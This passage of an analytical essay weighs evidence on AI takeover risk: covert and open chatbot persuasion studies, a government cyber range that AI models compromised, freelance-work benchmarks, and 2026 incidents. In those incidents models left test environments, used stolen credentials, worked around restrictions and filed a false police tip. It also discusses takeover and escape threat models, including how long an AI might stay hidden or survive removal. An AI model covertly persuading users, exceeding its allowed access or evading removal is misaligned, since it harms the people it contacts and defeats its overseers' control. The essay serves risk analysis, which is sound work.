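In the fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues measured behaviour as well as opinions. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. The canvassers increased the average donation by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21 pence.

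The effects then faded. Five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

All the participants had agreed to join a paid study, and a typical policy conversation lasted 14 minutes. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They gave 3,160 American voters a chatbot for four weeks, then randomly divided them into three groups for another eight. For one group, the chatbot secretly argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everybody, whenever the subject fitted the conversation. The other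 two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion changed support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from no change, although a broader measure of opinion showed a small effect. A single open conversation changed support by 21 points.

The covert chatbot had few opportunities to bring up basic income. It did so in only about 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of the people it was supposed to persuade never saw the message, even after the researchers added features that encouraged talk about the economy. But rarity does not fully explain the result, because people whose habits gave the chatbot more openings were no more persuaded. Its remarks were also short, typically 54 words per conversation compared with 212 for the open chatbot. Users still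 rated the covert chatbot as more biased than the control group did, and were less willing to keep using it.

The experiment could overstate or understate the danger. Velez and colleagues chose a topic on which few people have firm opinions, which should have made persuasion easier. But they also told the chatbot to be restrained and did not train it to persuade. A company or an AI that cared less about being noticed could push harder.

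Together, the two studies show that access to people matters as much as skill at persuading them. If a conversation moved opinion by 21 points but only one user in twenty agreed to have it, average opinion among all users would move by about 1 point, no more than it did under covert persuasion.

### Why agreement is not obedience

The most that participants in these experiments could lose by agreeing with the AI was a pound that the researchers had just given them. Nobody argued the other side or asked them to do anything risky or illegal. An AI that needed technicians to maintain its servers would need them to come back every day, even after their employers, families and the police had told them to stop.

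Because the effect fades, an AI that relied only on persuasion would have to keep persuading the same people, and the studies do not show whether repeated open conversations would preserve the effect. People usually also obey for other reasons, such as wages, laws, habit or threats, which neither experiment tested.

Average opinion may also be the wrong measure, because one of Karnofsky's hidden headquarters would need a few committed helpers rather than a small change in the views of millions. Neither study measured how many people would help an AI in this way. However, the AI would risk being reported each time it approached a possible helper. If each person had a 1 percent chance of reporting it to the authorities, the chance that none of a hundred people would do so is only about 37 percent.

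The results weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI would do no better than trained teams of people at persuading others to act against their own interests. In the experiments, elite debaters performed well below what AI could achieve. But the debaters worked alone, not in teams, and giving a pound to charity does little if anything to harm the giver's interests, so the experiments don't settle the exact prediction.

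### Breaking into computer networks

AI has improved at hacking faster than most defenders expected. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated network belonging to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the network's security. AISI had deliberately built a weak route into its earlier test networks, but not into this one.

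AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported in December that two OpenAI models took control of the network without human help in every run they completed. The figures below come from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
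| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Eight months earlier, Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete a much easier AISI test, on a small, weakly defended network, and it succeeded in just 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's chief executive said the institute had expected the new network to hold out much longer.

Several conditions helped the models. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, explains that the network had automated protection but no people or AI systems responding to the attack. A configuration error gave the models better starting access than AISI intended. AISI had also turned off the models' safeguards, and one of the network's protections was off for technical reasons. The network was small, had no real users and did not use cloud services, so it was unlike most organisations'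 networks. But AISI thinks the models could have done better with bigger budgets, better supporting software or human guidance.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports tests of the model on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39 percent of the challenges that Irregular classed as hard, up from 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the top class, "Elite".

Shulman's scenario requires an AI to compromise the computers that its own developers use to train and monitor it. The AISI result makes that more plausible than it was in 2023, because the models took over a research network that specialists had tried to secure. But the scenario also requires that nobody notice, and the test could not show whether the models would have stayed hidden, because no defenders were watching. If an attack set off alarms, people could respond by cutting the power, even if it had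 succeeded.

Outside the laboratory, human criminals have so far used AI mostly to exploit old weaknesses faster. In September, Martin (2026) wrote in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that nobody had yet seen a rise in attacks comparable to the record rate at which software makers were fixing flaws. By late November the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*), but it said that none of the weaknesses involved were new. Organisations that neglect basic security are therefore in the most danger now. These would include many of the hospitals and utilities whose defences worry Narayanan and Kapoor.

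### Earning money and running projects

An AI would need an income to pay for chips and human labour. The closest thing to a test of whether it could earn one is the Remote Labor Index, which gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that the model of that name, released in November 2026, scored 41.3 percent. The version before it had scored 17.9 percent, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 20.8 percent.

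A rise from 2.5 to 41.3 percent in thirteen months is very fast, and AI may soon be able to do a large share of the freelance work people do on computers. But the index measures only the work itself. Somebody else has already found the client and described the job, and the agent doesn't have to collect payment or stop anyone from freezing its account. When a company's AI does paid work today, the company gets the money.

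In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own research and reported that none met the standard it expects of its employees on any task. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data center. In research, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings.

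They also preferred their own output to better work by people. This bias is a more serious handicap for an AI acting alone than for one with an employer. An AI freelancer that fails on 59 percent of projects could still earn money if it knew which results were good enough to deliver, and its clients can send bad work back. An AI running a secret project for months would have nobody to correct it, so it would have to notice its own mistakes before they exposed it. METR's staff found that the evaluations models designed for them were useless, and they saw a similar weakness in the models' judgment.

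Epoch AI tested the models on only one small organisation's work, and many profitable businesses have employees who would not meet its high standard. The two results are compatible if AI can already do many well-defined jobs but can't yet be trusted to decide what is worth doing. Barak and Edelman predicted roughly this gap between short tasks and strategy.

### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had left a closed testing environment, reached the internet and used stolen credentials to enter Hugging Face's servers. *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (Veiga, 2026) reports that the models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one that OpenAI was still testing internally. Days later, Anthropic said that three of its models had broken into three other organisations during tests. Meta reported a similar case in August. Martin adds Google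 to the list and notes that the models got in by basic means in most of these cases.

GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, yet it was one of the models that entered the servers of a real company, Hugging Face. This suggests that a model can get into some real systems well before it can break into carefully secured ones, though the comparison isn't exact because a stronger model was also involved at Hugging Face.

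In a further report in October, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Anthropic described unintended actions Claude had taken on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In one case, Claude submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting this "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

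#### Amodei's warning and the sceptics' reply

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, cited the Hugging Face case in a September 2026 essay that called for the industry to slow down. He warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months unless companies spent more time on safeguards. He thought such a swarm could cause billions of dollars in damage, and more if AI became more powerful without better controls.

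Sceptics see the same events as failures of ordinary security. In *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (Ortutay, 2026), Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, says that the agents "did exactly what they were trained to do" and that the barriers around them were extremely lax. Some of OpenAI's agents had also exchanged messages through a public wiki, which Misra attributes to training that rewarded them for communicating. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, calls the Hugging Face case negligence. Veiga notes that people had also disabled some of the guardrails in the OpenAI and Anthropic cases.

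The sceptics are probably right about motive. An agent that goes around a barrier to finish its assigned task has not shown that it wants power, and none of the companies reported an agent trying to gain lasting control of anything. The agents' ability is still a concern, because an agent with harmful goals would use the same skills. It is also worrying that the weak barriers belonged to leading AI companies, which have more reason than almost anyone to build strong ones. Shulman's scenario begins with developers losing control of their own software, and he expected poor computer security to make that easier.

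Experts also disagree about what an AI could do after it got out. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of new technologies, told Ortutay that an AI might arrange to run on hardware its developer did not control, and then "there's no one to turn you off". John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, considers this completely unrealistic for now. He says the best current models need massive data centers, and few places in the world could host them.

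Thickstun's argument is strongest against a swarm of millions of copies, which would need an enormous number of chips. A single copy of a model with a trillion weights needs only a few, and many organisations own that many. Aguirre overstates his case too, because rented hardware still sits in someone's building. An AI that moved there would have escaped its developer but would still be in the vulnerable period, and the owner could switch it off after discovering what it was.

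The 2026 International AI Safety Report, written with advice from more than 100 independent experts, judged that current systems showed early signs of some abilities relevant to a loss of control, but not at a level that could enable one. It came out in February, before the summer's incidents and before either of the models that solved Zero Energy. Its judgment may still be correct, but it is weak evidence about those incidents or models.

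### What nobody has tested

Most of these tests ended where a takeover would start to become difficult. The median GPT-6 Astra run on Zero Energy lasted less than two days and ended once the model controlled the research network, and nobody then tried to remove it. A real company that discovered an intruder would rebuild its machines, change its passwords and call in specialists, who would learn from what the intruder did next.

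Even a modest chance of removal adds up over time. If defenders had a 10 percent chance each week of finding and removing an AI from a network, its chance of lasting six months would be only about 6 percent. An AI that could return as fast as people removed it would do better, but no test has measured how often an AI could do this. The covert persuasion lasted eight weeks, longer than any of the hacking tests, but that chatbot had no resources to protect. The Philadelphia case shows that people can go two months without noticing what an AI has done, but it doesn't show that they would be unable to undo it once they knew.

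AISI or a similar organisation could test this directly by adding human and AI defenders to a simulated network and running the simulation for months. The results would show how long a model could keep what it had gained and how much effort people would need to remove the model.

Turning access to computers into lasting physical control is even further from anything researchers have measured. Breaking a system is much easier than running it. In 2024, a faulty update from a cybersecurity company grounded flights and disrupted hospitals, banks and government offices around the world, as Ortutay recalls, but it gave nobody control of an airline or a hospital. An AI with access to a power company's computers might be able to cause a blackout, but it would still need engineers or robots to keep its own servers powered.

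Researchers can't test a whole takeover without creating the danger they want to measure, but they could safely test parts of the physical problem. For example, they could let an AI run a small, isolated factory and measure how long it keeps producing after the human staff stop cooperating.
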